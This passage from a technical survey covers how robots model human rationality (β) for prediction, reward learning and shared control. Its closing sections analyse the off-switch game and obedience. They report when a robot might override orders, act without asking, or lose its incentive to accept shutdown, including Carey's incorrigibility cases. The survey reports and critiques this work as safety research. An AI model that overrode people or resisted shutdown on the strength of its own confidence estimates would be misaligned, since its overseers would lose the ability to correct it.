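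A car that prepared for both possibilities throughout kept an average distance of 0.73 metres, but it ended up an average of 6.9 metres from its goal, while the car that waited and then committed ended up 3.4 metres from its goal. The runs varied widely, so these averages do not show that waiting prevented every collision.

### Updating a safety set as confidence changes

A robot that relies on reachability analysis has to recalculate the reachable set whenever β changes, and for a car this usually takes too long. Designers can calculate a few sets in advance, but the robot then has to use the closest one, which may be too small or much too large.

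In *Online Update of Safety Assurances Using Confidence-Based Predictions*, Nakamura and Bansal (2022) train a neural network in advance to give the set for any range of steering and acceleration. When β changes, the robot only has to look up the new range. Checking for a collision took 0.0037 seconds on average.

Nakamura and Bansal take their predictions from Trajectron++, a neural network that forecasts how road users will move. For each moment, it gives a bell curve centered on the most likely action. They divide the curve's variance by β, so a low β widens it. This is a Boltzmann model in which the value of an action falls with the square of its distance from the most likely action. β ranges from 0.03, which makes the curve 5.8 times as wide, to 1, which leaves it unchanged. The robot updates the probabilities of these two extremes after each observation and uses their probability-weighted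 average as its β.

They tested this on two traffic scenes in which the forecasts were poor. In both, the self-driving car approaches a junction at 21 metres per second and brakes if the other car's reachable set for the next three seconds crosses its path.

| Scene | Distance from the stop line when braking starts, with β estimated | The same distance with unchanged forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| The other car makes a U-turn from the far lane | 52.5 m | 10.5 m |
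| The other car fails to give way at a stop sign | 47.8 m | 5.8 m |

The car can brake at up to 10 metres per second squared, so it needs 22 metres to stop. With β estimated, it stopped before the line in both scenes using less than half its maximum braking, whereas with unchanged forecasts it braked as hard as it could and still crashed. Estimating β gave about two seconds' more warning in the U-turn scene.

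These scenes show that the method can prevent a crash, but not how often it would. Nakamura and Bansal looked for rare situations in which the forecasts would probably fail and adjusted the lowest β by hand until the car was safe in both scenes without being too cautious. A fair test would use the same value in new scenes, including ordinary traffic, where unnecessary braking is also a danger.

The reachable sets also don't cover the worst case, because they are built from a limited range of actions and a driver who swerves harder could leave them. To get this range, the researchers keep only the middle 7.5 per cent of the bell curve. Even at the lowest β, the range extends only about half a standard deviation of the original forecast to either side. The sets are wider than this suggests, since they allow the driver to stay at the edge of the range for the whole three seconds.

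The lowest β affects both how cautious the robot becomes and how quickly it regains confidence. Nakamura and Bansal found that confidence fell equally fast for every lowest value they tried, but recovered more slowly when that value was higher. Recovery slows because a higher value makes the two bell curves more alike, so an accurate forecast is weaker evidence that the model is working again.

### Relying less on exact probabilities

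The methods so far work poorly if the initial probabilities are badly wrong or if the model gives too little probability to what the person does. Bansal and colleagues use the probabilities only to discard unlikely actions. At each future step, their robot removes actions whose probability is below a cut-off and treats the rest as equally possible. It predicts how each remaining action would change the person's position. It also predicts how the action would change the robot's belief, because the new belief determines which actions it will keep at the next step. The result is a set of positions for the robot to avoid, without probabilities for each.

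The example with three headings shows why the initial belief matters less. With a cut-off of 5 per cent, the robot keeps the sideways step in its prediction whenever β = 0.1 has a probability above 14 per cent. Starting at 20 per cent or 80 therefore gives the same prediction for the first step. At 13 per cent, the robot drops the sideways step completely, whereas an ordinary prediction would still give it a probability of nearly 5 per cent.

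Bansal and colleagues state that the method is safe when the robot keeps every action whose probability under the person's true behaviour is at least the cut-off. The set then contains every position the person can reach through such actions, even if the robot has the exact probabilities wrong. A cut-off of zero gives the full forward reachable set, while a high cut-off can leave out places where the person may well go.

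In the main example, the robot expects a person to walk to one of two goals, but the person walks straight between them to a third. An ordinary prediction gives too little probability to the positions straight ahead of the person, and in simulation the robot collides with them. With the new method, the robot keeps the straight heading in its prediction because that heading is reasonably likely under either goal, and the robot goes safely around the person. The researchers repeated this with a real wheeled robot and a person tracked with motion-capture cameras.

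A disadvantage is that the set treats a series of fairly unlikely actions as no less possible than a single one. At equal initial probabilities, one sideways step has a probability of 16 per cent, two in a row 5 per cent, and five in a row about 0.2 per cent. The set still includes the place those five steps lead to. The robot therefore avoids more space than the probabilities require, though usually much less than the full reachable set. It also can't tell which parts of the set are the most dangerous, which it would need to know to choose the safest way across.

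### Predicting for several people at once

The 2018 drone flew slowly around one person. Bajcsy describes a later system with two drones and two people in one room. The system predicts each person's movements separately, so when the two people walk around each other, both seem to leave their expected routes. The system's estimate of β for each person falls, and one of the drones waits until they have passed.

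Predicting for more people, or for a faster robot, requires faster computation. *Fast Confidence-Aware Human Prediction via Hardware-accelerated Bayesian Inference for Safe Robot Navigation* (Lu, Bui and colleagues, 2026) replaces the calculation over every possible position with 8,192 simulated walks. Each walk starts at the person's current position, with β and a goal sampled together from the robot's current belief, and each step is sampled from the Boltzmann model. The share of walks at a given place and time estimates the probability that the person will be there then.

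The walks do not depend on each other, so a graphics processor (GPU) can calculate them all at once. These are the times for predicting one person's next ten steps:

| Hardware and program | Seconds |
|---|---|
| Ordinary processor, plain Python | 2.493 |
| Ordinary processor, compiled | 0.229 |
| GPU, not compiled | 3.253 |
| GPU, compiled | 0.008 |

The fastest version, which runs on a GPU, can make 125 predictions a second. Lu and colleagues describe it as 300 times faster than plain Python on an ordinary processor, but much of this gain comes from compiling the program, or translating it into efficient machine instructions beforehand. The compiled version on an ordinary processor makes four predictions a second, so the GPU is still about 29 times faster.

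They tested the system on a wheeled robot in a 9.6 by 5.4 metre room, where people walked between randomly chosen goals. With five people, the system updated all the predictions 11 times a second, and the robot averaged 0.7 metres per second. With two people and a different planner, it updated them 45 times a second, and the robot reached 1.1 metres per second. At 11 updates a second, someone walking at a normal pace moves about 13 centimetres between predictions.

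The robot was less cautious than Fisac and colleagues' drone. Its planner penalised positions with a collision risk of 10 per cent or more, whereas the drone's rejected any above 1 per cent, and it had no margin for tracking error. If it could not find a clear path in time, it kept to the previous one. Lu and colleagues report some near-misses, which they attribute to inaccurate tracking and to people behaving differently from the model. They also noticed that people often changed course because of the robot. They did not compare the robot with one that used a fixed β, so the experiment shows that the method is fast enough for a crowded room but not how much it improves safety.

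With several people in the room, the predictions at first filled most of the free space and the robot became too cautious. Lu and colleagues solved this by ruling out fast movements for anyone standing still. They gave these movements a value of minus infinity, which makes their probability practically zero at every β in the model. The robot therefore cannot predict that someone will suddenly run from a standstill, even at its lowest confidence. The restriction ends once the camera detects the person moving, but by then they may already be close to the robot. Lowering β can make unlikely actions more likely, but it does not protect against actions that the designer has ruled out.

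## Finding out why behaviour fits the model poorly

A low β indicates that a robot's predictions are poor, but not why. Suppose a woman keeps pushing a robot arm off its planned path while it carries her coffee, and her pushes fit the robot's model badly. Her hand may be unsteady. She may want the mug kept away from her cat, a preference missing from the robot's reward function. Or she may overestimate how far the arm swings when it turns, and push too early every time.

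If her hand is unsteady, the robot should average over many pushes. If the cat is the reason, the designer should add it to the model, and if she misjudges the swing, the designer should model that misjudgement. Lowering β makes the robot discount her pushes in all three cases, which is right for an unsteady hand but only a stopgap for the other two.

### Checks that separate the causes

Asking a person the same question twice can help show whether their errors are random. If someone picks the better of two options 75 per cent of the time and errs at random, their two answers will agree 62.5 per cent of the time (0.75² + 0.25²). If another person's answers fit the model equally badly but agree 95 per cent of the time, that person probably has a reason for the apparent mistakes. The designer should leave enough time between the two questions that the person does not just repeat the first answer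 from memory.

Looking at where the mistakes occur also helps. Suppose someone answers 40 comparison questions about an assigned reward and gets ten wrong, nine of them among the ten questions where one path passes close to a person. If every answer had an independent 25 per cent chance of being wrong, those ten questions would contain nine or more mistakes about once in 34,000 times. The designer should confirm such a pattern on new questions, because anyone who tries enough ways of grouping the answers will find a cluster by chance.

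Another check is whether any candidate reward explains the behaviour. Ghosal and colleagues compared the choice probabilities of simulated biased people with those of a Boltzmann model under many rewards. For some strongly optimistic or pessimistic people, none of the rewards gave a close match. A good fit is weaker evidence than a poor one, because wrong rewards can fit equally well.

A missing feature and a bias can both produce mistakes that recur in the same places, so the designer has to change the situation to tell them apart. If the woman stops pushing when the cat leaves the room, the cat was probably the reason. If she stops once the robot displays its planned path, she was probably misjudging the swing.

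| Cause | Answers to a repeated question | Where the misfit occurs | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random error | Vary | Everywhere, but mostly between options of similar value | Fit β and collect more answers |
| Missing goal or feature | Mostly stay the same | Where the missing goal or feature is at stake | Add it to the model |
| Systematic bias | Mostly stay the same | Where the bias applies, such as risky or delayed outcomes | Model the bias |

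The causes can also occur together, and the table does not list them all. For example, people who distrust a robot may act in ways that none of these remedies would account for.

### Features missing from the model

*Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that a model's features inevitably miss some of what matters to the person demonstrating a task. A robot may still be able to detect that something is missing.

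*Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) tested this with a robot arm whose reward function had three features: efficient movement, distance from the table and distance from a laptop. The robot assigned a probability to every pairing of 19 combinations of feature weights with nine values of β from 0.01 to 100. Each set of weights had length 1 so that the values of β were comparable.

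Twelve people guided the arm as it carried a cup from a shelf to a table, past the laptop. When the researchers asked them to keep the cup away from the laptop, the robot inferred the right weights and a high β from 10 of the 12 demonstrations. The other two came too close to the laptop. When the researchers pooled all 12, the right weights were still the most probable, but with a β of about 1, compared with 100 for a good single demonstration.

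The researchers also asked people to keep the cup away from their own bodies, which was not one of the robot's features. The probability was then spread almost evenly over every set of weights, at the lowest values of β. Noise had also lowered β, but one set of weights had remained clearly more probable than the rest.

This difference disappears when a missing feature is correlated with a known one. When people started from another position, some of the paths that avoided their bodies also avoided the laptop, and the robot became confident that they cared about the laptop. Moving the laptop between demonstrations would break the correlation.

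The robot may also have the right feature but measure it in the wrong way. When the researchers asked people to keep the cup close to the table, most lowered it gradually. But the robot added up the distance from the table over the whole path, so the best path under its model was to lower the cup to just above the table immediately and keep it there. A single natural demonstration therefore looked noisy and left several sets of weights plausible, although all 12 demonstrations together identified the right set.

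Bobu and colleagues suggest that a robot should flag a poor fit when the most probable β is below a threshold for every candidate reward. It could then ask the person for clarification or ignore the input. They acknowledge that this test cannot distinguish a missing feature from a failure of the Boltzmann model. The test also becomes less sensitive as the set of candidate rewards grows, because a large set will usually contain one that explains any given demonstration. The robot then needs many varied demonstrations to discover that no single reward explains them all.

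### Corrections that waste effort

When a person pushes a robot's arm to change something the robot's model leaves out, the push will usually also change something the model includes. Suppose a person pushes the arm away from their body, and this also brings it closer to the table. If the model includes the arm's distance from the table but not its distance from the person, the robot will learn to keep its arm low.

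Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018), in *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces*, reduce this problem by checking whether the person wasted effort. The robot calculates the smallest push that would have changed its known features by the same amount, and estimates

β = k / (2 × (effort of the actual push − effort of the smallest push)).

Effort is the squared size of the push, and k is the number of dimensions in which the person can push. Suppose k is 2, and the smallest push that would have lowered the arm by the observed amount is 3 units straight down. If the person pushed 3 units down and 4 sideways, the effort was 25 instead of 9, and β is about 0.06. If they pushed 3 down and 0.5 sideways, β is 4. The person who pushed hard sideways probably wanted something other than a lower arm.

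The researchers recorded pushes from 12 people, each trying to change a particular feature, to learn which values of β to expect. The calculated β was higher when the robot's model included that feature than when it didn't (p = 0.0017). The p-value may overstate the evidence because the test used many measurements from each person.

The robot compares each new β with these recorded values to estimate the probability that the push concerned a feature it knows, and scales its learning by that probability. Suppose a push lowers the arm by 3 units and the learning rate is 0.1. A robot without this scaling would raise the weight on staying low by 0.3. A robot that saw only a 20 per cent probability that the push was about the table would raise it by 0.06.

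In the main study, 12 people corrected a robot that carried a cup either too high or at the wrong angle. The researchers varied whether the robot's model included the relevant feature, and whether the robot scaled its learning or always learned at the full rate. They measured regret as the difference in features between the robot's path and the desired one. Scaling the learning reduced regret when the relevant feature was missing (p = 0.001), but made no significant difference when it was present.

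Participants also reported less unintended learning, including less need to undo their own corrections (p = 0.0046). They did not report that the robot understood them or did the task any better. This makes sense, because ignoring a push keeps the robot from learning the wrong thing but doesn't teach it what the person wants. Someone who wants the cup upright would still have to straighten it on every trip.

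### Withholding help and learning a new goal

In shared control, a person steers a robot while the robot adds its own movements to help. If the robot infers the wrong goal, the person has to work against it.

A robot can be almost certain of a goal that explains the person's behaviour poorly, because the probabilities of the known goals must add up to one. Suppose a person's movements have a probability of one in a million under goal A and one in a billion under goal B. If the robot initially considered the goals equally likely, it is now 99.9 per cent sure of A, even though the person is probably doing something else.

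Zurek, Bobu and colleagues (2021), in *Situational Confidence Assistance for Lifelong Shared Autonomy*, therefore base the amount of help on a separate β for each goal:

β = (number of steps × k) / (2 × wasted cost).

The wasted cost is how much more the person's path will cost than the best path to that goal, assuming they finish it perfectly from now on. The variable k is the number of dimensions of the robot's movement. In practice, the researchers add a constant to the wasted cost so that a perfect path doesn't make β infinite.

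The robot takes the most likely goal and leaves the person 1/β of the control, or all of it if β is 1 or less. Suppose someone has taken ten steps in three dimensions. If they have wasted 3 units of cost, β is 5 and they keep 20 per cent of the control. If they have wasted 30, β is 0.5 and the robot does not interfere. The value of β depends on the units of cost, so whether it exceeds the cut-off of 1 does too.

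When β is low for every known goal, the robot can ask for demonstrations, learn a cost function for the new goal and add it to its list. The new goal can be a skill as well as a place. In one test, it was pouring from a cup.

Eleven people tried the system by steering a simulated arm with a keyboard. The researchers compared it with no help and with a standard method that assumed β = 1 and helped more as the arm approached the predicted goal.

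| Task | Result with help based on β |
|---|---|
| Known goal | Fewer key presses than with no help, and similar results to standard help |
| New goal or skill, before learning | Fewer key presses and smaller errors than with standard help, and similar results to no help |
| New goal, after five demonstrations | Fewer key presses than with no help, but no smaller errors |
| Pouring, after five demonstrations | Fewer key presses and smoother movement than with no help |

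Before learning, the robot helped by not interfering. Standard assistance pulled people towards a known goal near their path, and in the pouring task it stopped some of them from pouring at all.

Zurek and colleagues warn that a person who moves very erratically toward a known goal may appear to be pursuing a new one. The robot would then withdraw its help from someone with a tremor, who may need it most. A designer could reduce this risk by first measuring the person's usual β on a known goal, then having the robot look for values well below that instead of using the same cut-off for everyone.

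### Features the person overlooked

A person may neglect a feature while teaching, even though it matters to them and the model includes it. Someone concentrating on keeping a mug away from a laptop may forget to keep it away from people. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) represent this in *Asking Smarter Questions* with a separate coefficient, β, for each feature. A feature with value φ and weight w contributes β × w × φ to the exponent of the Boltzmann formula, and its β is zero if the person ignored it.

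Because only the product of β and w affects behaviour, a feature the person overlooked looks the same as one they do not care about. To tell the two apart, the robot uses variation in the demonstrations to find features the person did not control well, and asks a language model which features are relevant to the task.

The robot then discards what it inferred from the demonstrations about the overlooked features and keeps what it learned about the others. It asks the person to compare pairs of trajectories that differ mainly in the overlooked features. In simulations of two tabletop tasks, this method earned 13 per cent more reward than standard questioning after five questions, and 11.3 per cent more after ten.

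Merker and colleagues also tested an explanation that tells the person which feature the robot is unsure about. In a study with 12 people, the targeted questions and the explanation each improved the learned reward (p < 0.001 for both), and combining them helped more than their separate effects would suggest. The researchers had told the robot which feature was overlooked, so the study did not test whether the robot could identify that feature itself. In simulation, when the robot wrongly classed a well-taught feature as overlooked, it started with a worse reward because it had discarded useful information.

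Explanations can also narrow people's attention too much. In simulations with one overlooked feature, explanations helped at first, but the learned reward later got worse. The answers showed which option was better on that feature, but not how much the feature should count relative to the others. One participant also said they weren't sure how much priority to give it.

### People who err in a consistent direction

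Assuming a Boltzmann model for a biased person can be worse than learning nothing from them. *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) simulated people with several biases, including short-sightedness, optimism and an exaggerated sense of control over chance events. In the smallest tasks, the robot saw up to 30 steps of behaviour and had to identify the true reward among 64 candidates. Its score was the logarithm of the probability it gave to the true reward.

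If the candidates are equally probable at first, a robot that learns nothing gives the true reward a probability of 1.6 per cent. A robot that misreads a bias can become confident in a wrong reward and give the true one a far lower probability. In one example, a simulated person who plans only four steps ahead walks to a nearby reward because a more distant one is beyond those four steps. Under the Boltzmann model, the walk is evidence that the nearby reward is worth nearly as much as the distant one, or more.

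The robot often did much better with a rough model of the person's bias than with a Boltzmann model. In many cases, it learned more even when it assumed the right type of bias with the wrong strength. It also did better when it wrongly assumed that a person with a fixed planning horizon discounted the future too steeply.

A biased person can reveal more about their preferences than a rational one if the robot knows the bias. In a simulated driving task with four possible rewards, a driver who planned seven steps ahead merged between two cars whatever their preferences, so the robot learned almost nothing. A driver who planned three steps ahead tried to overtake if they cared enough about speed, so the robot's uncertainty about the reward fell by half.

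Chan and colleagues compared the correct models with a Boltzmann model whose β was fixed at 10, so some of the harm they found may come from an excessive β rather than from the Boltzmann form. Ghosal and colleagues found that fitting β helps with short-sighted people but not with optimists. This is probably because optimists err in one direction, towards gambles, while lowering β makes every inferior option more probable, including the cautious ones that an optimist avoids.

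Attitudes to risk show why no β can fix an error of this kind. *When Humans Aren't Optimal* (Kwon, Biyik and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of choosing between 100 dollars for certain and an 80 per cent chance of 130 dollars. The gamble is worth 104 dollars on average, but most people take the 100. A Boltzmann model based on average winnings predicts that most people will gamble at every positive β, and that they will split evenly at β = 0. A negative β would fit this choice, but it would also predict that people prefer 50 dollars to 100.

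Kwon and colleagues instead use cumulative prospect theory, a model from behavioural economics in which people distort probabilities and weigh losses more heavily than gains. With the typical distortion that Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman estimated in 1992, people treat an 80 per cent chance as about 61 per cent. The gamble then seems worth about 79 dollars, and the model predicts the cautious choice. In user studies of driving and stacking cups with a robot, this model predicted people's choices better than the Boltzmann model. Estimating its extra parameters requires data from risky choices, since how a person distorts probabilities can't be inferred from choices between guaranteed outcomes.

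For cases where the designer does not know what the bias is, *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (Laidlaw and Dragan, 2022) models people's habits instead of their separate actions. An ordinary Boltzmann model draws each action independently, so if two ways round a kitchen counter are equally good, it predicts a 50 per cent chance that a person will go left, even after they have gone left five times in a row. Laidlaw and Dragan instead assume that the person has a policy, meaning a fixed probability for each action in each situation, and that better policies are exponentially more probable. The robot learns the policy by watching the person. In the kitchen example, every probability of going left is equally likely at first, and after five left turns the robot predicts another with a probability of 86 per cent.

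Laidlaw and Dragan's model predicted people's behaviour in *Overcooked*, a cooperative cooking game, about as well as models trained to imitate human players, but with far less data. Imitation requires many examples from similar situations. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) makes the related point that when data are limited or the situation is new, a model needs stronger assumptions about how people act. Laidlaw and Dragan's model assumes that the robot already knows the reward, so it helps with prediction but does not by itself solve reward inference.

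### Sensible choices based on false beliefs

A person can also choose well given their beliefs but be wrong about the world. Suppose a delivery driver wrongly thinks a street is closed and always goes round it. A robot that assumes she knows the street is open will infer that she dislikes the street.

More demonstrations may not correct this, because the driver never enters the street and so never finds out that it is open. *Epistemic Traps* (Xu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) analyses this kind of trap mathematically for AI agents. The agent has only incorrect models of the world to choose from, and adopts the one that best fits the results of its own actions. Its behaviour can then stay wrong indefinitely, because those actions keep producing data that support the false model. The driver is in a similar position, although the analysis does not cover human teachers. The robot could test its explanation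 by telling her that the street is open and seeing whether she starts to use it.

The false belief may also be the robot's. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026) studies a learner that cannot see the full state of the world and has an inaccurate model of how it changes. Limited data causes part of the error in the learned reward, and the learner's mistaken beliefs cause another part. Asking for more comparisons reduces only the first part, so a designer who finds a persistent misfit should also check the robot's sensors and its model of the environment.

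### How accurate the model has to be

Every model of a person is somewhat wrong, so designers need to know how much damage a small error can do. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) prove that the damage can be very large in the worst case but is bounded under certain assumptions.

With continuous actions, such as turning a dial, the inferred reward can be badly wrong in the worst case even if the model is very close to the person. For any set of observed actions, and however small the allowed difference between model and person, there is a possible person for whom the squared error in the inferred reward is more than half the largest possible.

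The researchers construct such a person by changing the probabilities only around the actions that the robot happened to observe. In their example, the person's true reward is very different from the one the robot infers. Given this true reward, the person is a billion times more likely than the model predicts to choose a setting within a tiny interval around the observed one. The interval has to be far narrower than a billionth of the dial, or the person's overall behaviour would differ noticeably from the model. Real people are very unlikely to favour the exact settings in the data so precisely.

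The more encouraging result is a bound:

expected squared error in the reward ≤ (2 / c) × average divergence.

The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how far the model's choice probabilities are from the person's, averaged over the situations the person encounters. It is 0 when the probabilities are identical. The bound requires the logarithm of each action's probability to curve downwards as the reward parameters change, with a curvature of at least c, for both the person and the model. This rules out someone who becomes less likely to choose vanilla as the value of chocolate rises, then more likely again as it rises further.

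For example, suppose one option is better than another by 1 unit, the person chooses with β = 2, and the robot assumes β = 1 and considers gaps from 0 to 2. With unlimited data, the robot infers a gap of 2, so the squared error is 1. The divergence is 0.067 and c is 0.07, which gives a bound of 1.9.

The bound is much weaker for consistent people, because c becomes very small when choices are nearly certain. For gaps between 0 and 1, the multiplier 2 / c is about 10 at β = 1 and about 440 at β = 10. The bound can also be too large to be useful when the person has false beliefs. Hong and colleagues show that the divergence is then at most a constant times the error in those beliefs, but this constant is 80,000 with four actions, rewards of at most 1 and a discount factor of 0.99. The result guarantees that the reward error disappears as the model approaches the truth, but not that the error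 is small when the model is only fairly good.

Hong and colleagues' bound assumes that the data identify a single best reward. Skalse and Abate prove that a tiny error in the discount factor can badly distort the learned reward, but in their setting the learner can add rewards and penalties that cancel out without changing the fit, so c is zero and the bound does not apply. The bound is therefore more relevant to a robot that learns a few weights than to one that learns a flexible reward function with a neural network.

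They also tested the relationship with real people. Ten people tried to land a simulated spacecraft on a pad whose location the robot had to infer. The pilots tended to compensate too little for gravity and often crashed before moving far enough sideways. The researchers trained one model to imitate all ten pilots and gradually mixed it into the robot's original model of a near-perfect pilot. As the mixture came closer to the pilots' behaviour, the robot's estimate of the pad's location improved.

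In this test, the robot had to learn only one number, and each change moved its model directly towards the pilots' behaviour. A designer who adds a bias by hand can't be sure of the same result, because the change may improve predictions in some situations and worsen them in others. The designer can check by assigning people a goal and seeing whether the new model recovers it more accurately than a Boltzmann model with a fitted β.

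## Deciding when to defer to a person who makes mistakes

A robot can also use β to decide whether to let a person overrule it. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyses a simple version of this decision. A robot considering an action can take it without asking, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the person either allow it or switch the robot off. The robot aims to do what is best for the person but is unsure of the action's value to them, u. The person knows u but sometimes makes the wrong choice.

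Switching off is worth 0, and acting is worth the average of u over the robot's beliefs. If the robot defers, the person gets u when they allow the action and 0 when they don't. Each possible u therefore counts in proportion to the probability that the person allows it. For a Boltzmann person choosing between u and 0, this gives

value of deferring = E[u × 1 / (1 + exp(−β · u))],

where E means the average over the robot's beliefs about u. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues write the coefficient the other way up, so that zero describes a perfect chooser.

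Suppose a robot is deciding whether to throw out a pile of papers. There is an 80 per cent chance that the papers are rubbish, in which case throwing them out is worth 2, and a 20 per cent chance that the person still needs them, in which case it is worth −1. Throwing them out without asking has an expected value of 0.8 × 2 − 0.2 × 1 = 1.40.

| β | Person allows the good action | Person allows the bad action | Value of deferring |
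|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 0.70 |
| 0.5 | 73% | 38% | 1.09 |
| 1 | 88% | 27% | 1.36 |
| 1.13 | 91% | 24% | 1.40 |
| 3 | 99.8% | 5% | 1.59 |

At β = 1, the person prevents harm worth 0.15 on average but blocks good actions worth 0.19, so the robot does slightly better by not asking. Asking and not asking do equally well near β = 1.13.

Deferring to a person who never errs is never worse than acting or switching off, however confident the robot is. With anyone else, whether to defer depends on the robot's confidence. If the robot were 50 per cent sure that the papers were rubbish, it should defer to anyone with a β above 0.42. At 95 per cent the threshold is 1.88, and at 99 per cent it is 2.68. A robot that is certain gains nothing by asking and loses something whenever the person might be wrong. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept that in some cases a robot should not defer. They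 give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, and say it should not offer the toddler an off switch.

When the robot's belief about u follows a bell curve, they show that the gain from deferring is

variance of u × average slope − |mean of u| × probability of a correction.

The slope is how much the probability of permission rises with each extra unit of value. A correction is a choice that goes against the robot's best guess. The second term is what the robot would lose if corrections came at random. At β = 0, the slope is zero and only this loss remains.

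### Which error is safer

A robot that underestimates β overrides competent people. If it assumes β = 0.5 for someone whose β is really 3, it throws out the papers without asking, for an average loss of 0.19. If it makes the opposite mistake, it defers too much to someone who often chooses badly, and the average loss is 0.31.

Underestimating β is usually the milder error in reward learning, so a designer may lower β as a precaution. If the robot then uses the same value to decide when to defer, it will be more likely to overrule its owner.

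The losses of 0.19 and 0.31, which seem to favour underestimation even here, assume that the robot is right about what the action might be worth. Suppose the pile may contain a passport, which makes the bad outcome worth −10, but the robot thinks it is worth −1. Acting is then worth −0.40, while deferring to a person with β = 1 is worth 1.41, because the person would almost never let the robot throw out a passport. The robot still acts, because it calculates that acting is slightly better than deferring. A person's answer depends on the true value of the action, so it can correct the robot's mistakes about value as well as supply information the robot lacks.

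The loss from deferring too much is also limited. Unless β is negative, the person allows good actions at least half the time and bad ones at most half the time, so deferring is worth at least half as much as acting. This holds only if switching off is harmless and the person can answer in time, and neither is true for a car on a motorway.

### Obeying orders while learning from them

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli et al., 2017) models a person who gives a robot a series of orders. In each round, the person orders one of several actions, and the robot decides whether to obey. The value of an action depends on its features and on weights that only the person knows. Each order is evidence about these weights, so the robot gradually learns when an order is likely to be a mistake.

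A robot that has a correct model and chooses the best action given its beliefs provably does at least as well on average as one that always obeys. The two behave identically only if the person never errs. As the first robot learns the weights that describe the person's preferences, it comes to obey only the orders that are best for the person. Its advantage over the obedient robot is larger when the person is less rational, but takes longer to appear because each order reveals less about the weights. Simulations with ten actions and ten features showed the same pattern.

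Whether the robot obeys an order depends on β, the rationality coefficient it assumes for the person. Suppose it assigns a 90 per cent probability to the person preferring coffee to tea by one unit, and 10 per cent to the reverse, and the person orders tea. If the robot assumes β = 1, the order raises the probability that the person prefers tea to only 23 per cent, so it brings coffee. If it assumes β = 3, the probability rises to 69 per cent and it brings tea. Underestimating β, by assuming 1 when the true value is 3, therefore makes the robot override an order it should follow.

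Milli and colleagues show that a robot can avoid this by acting on the maximum-likelihood estimate of the weights, which ignores the robot's prior beliefs. A wrong β then only rescales the estimated weights, so this robot brings tea at every positive β. It also obeys a first order if any other robot that acts on estimated weights would. But it discards prior knowledge that may be correct. If the person's β is 1, the robot that brings coffee is right 77 per cent of the time.

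Errors in the robot's features matter more than errors in the rationality coefficient. In the simulations, the maximum-likelihood robot disobeyed too often when its model lacked features the person cared about, and it could do worse than a robot that always obeyed. Adding irrelevant features made it too obedient, but it still did better than the robot that always obeyed. Milli and colleagues therefore recommend giving the robot too many features rather than too few.

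"Should Robots be Obedient?" suggests a test for whether a robot's model of a person's preferences is missing features. The robot obeys the first ten orders regardless, and checks whether it would have obeyed each one if it had been the first order it received. If the model has the right features, the robot should nearly always find that it would have obeyed. If it often finds that it would not have, it concludes that its model is incomplete and keeps obeying. In simulation, the test improved the results when features were missing and did no harm otherwise. The simulated people all followed the Boltzmann model, so the experiments do not show how well the test would work with someone who has a systematic bias.

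### Overriding people on an uncertain estimate

Many people would object to a robot that decides not to defer to a person because it has estimated a low β for them. Carey (2017) makes a more general version of this objection in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*. He constructs cases in which a programmer's error in the robot's reward function removes its incentive to follow shutdown commands. He argues that obedience should depend on something easier to get right, such as one small module that engineers have verified, rather than on the robot's whole model of what people want.

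The objection is especially strong for β, because an error in the robot's model can distort its estimates of both the action's value and the person's rationality. In the earlier example of the woman and her cat, the robot arm overestimates the value of its planned path and lowers its estimate of β, so it becomes less willing to let her stop it just when she has good reason to. A drone with a low estimate of β gives people more room, but a robot that uses the same estimate to decide whether to defer gives less weight to their attempts to correct it.

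Being uncertain about β does not make the robot defer more. Suppose the robot with the papers thinks β is equally likely to be 0.5 or 3. Deferring is then worth 1.34 on average, less than acting, so the robot acts. If it had instead used the mean of the two values, 1.75, it would have valued deferring at 1.52 and deferred. If it could learn the true value of β before deciding, it would get 1.49 on average, so it should be willing to spend some effort testing the person's judgement before overriding them.

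Assuming a high β does not always protect the person either. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fisac, 2026) gives an example in which a person and a robot take turns building one of two shapes from blocks. The first shape requires the next block to go at the side. The second needs one block at the side and one on top, in either order. The person wants the first shape and places a block at the side. Even a robot that assumes the person is perfectly rational only doubles its odds on the first shape, because half the people who want the second would also start at the side. If the robot initially gave the first shape a probability of 25 per cent, it now gives it 40 per cent and finishes the wrong shape.

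Lazarski and Fisac solve this by having the robot treat the move as a deliberate signal. Someone who wanted the second shape could have made that clear by placing the block on top, so a block at the side indicates the first. They prove that this reasoning identifies the goal in one step for a certain class of tasks, and test it on the block-building example.

The analysis by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggests one reply to the objection, that the real fault is the robot's overconfidence. A robot with a realistic view of its own uncertainty would defer more often. They warn against making the robot more uncertain than the evidence warrants, because that makes it less useful, particularly when it has many actions to choose from. The reply is incomplete, since a robot cannot easily allow for something its model cannot represent, such as a cat.

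Another approach is to leave β out of the decision. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) gives shutdown instructions absolute priority, so no amount of task value can outweigh one. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) also ranks safety above the task, and shows that if the robot learns these priorities only approximately, violations grow in proportion to its errors. The paper's guarantee that people benefit overall still assumes an overseer who shuts the system down when the task is expected to do harm.

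If shutdown commands had absolute priority, a toddler could control a self-driving car. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) limits the duty to accept shutdown to specified circumstances, so a designer could decide in advance that small children cannot stop a moving car. Such a rule is easier to check than a rationality coefficient β that the car estimates while driving.

The off-switch game also combines acting without asking and disabling the off switch into one move, but a designer can separate them. A robot can act without asking and still stop when someone presses the button. If it uses β only to decide when to ask, underestimating β leads to too few questions, but the person keeps control. This separation helps most when the action takes time or the person can undo it. It doesn't help if the robot does something irreversible, such as burning papers, before anyone notices, so irreversible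 actions need a stricter rule for asking.

### When the person's rationality is unknown

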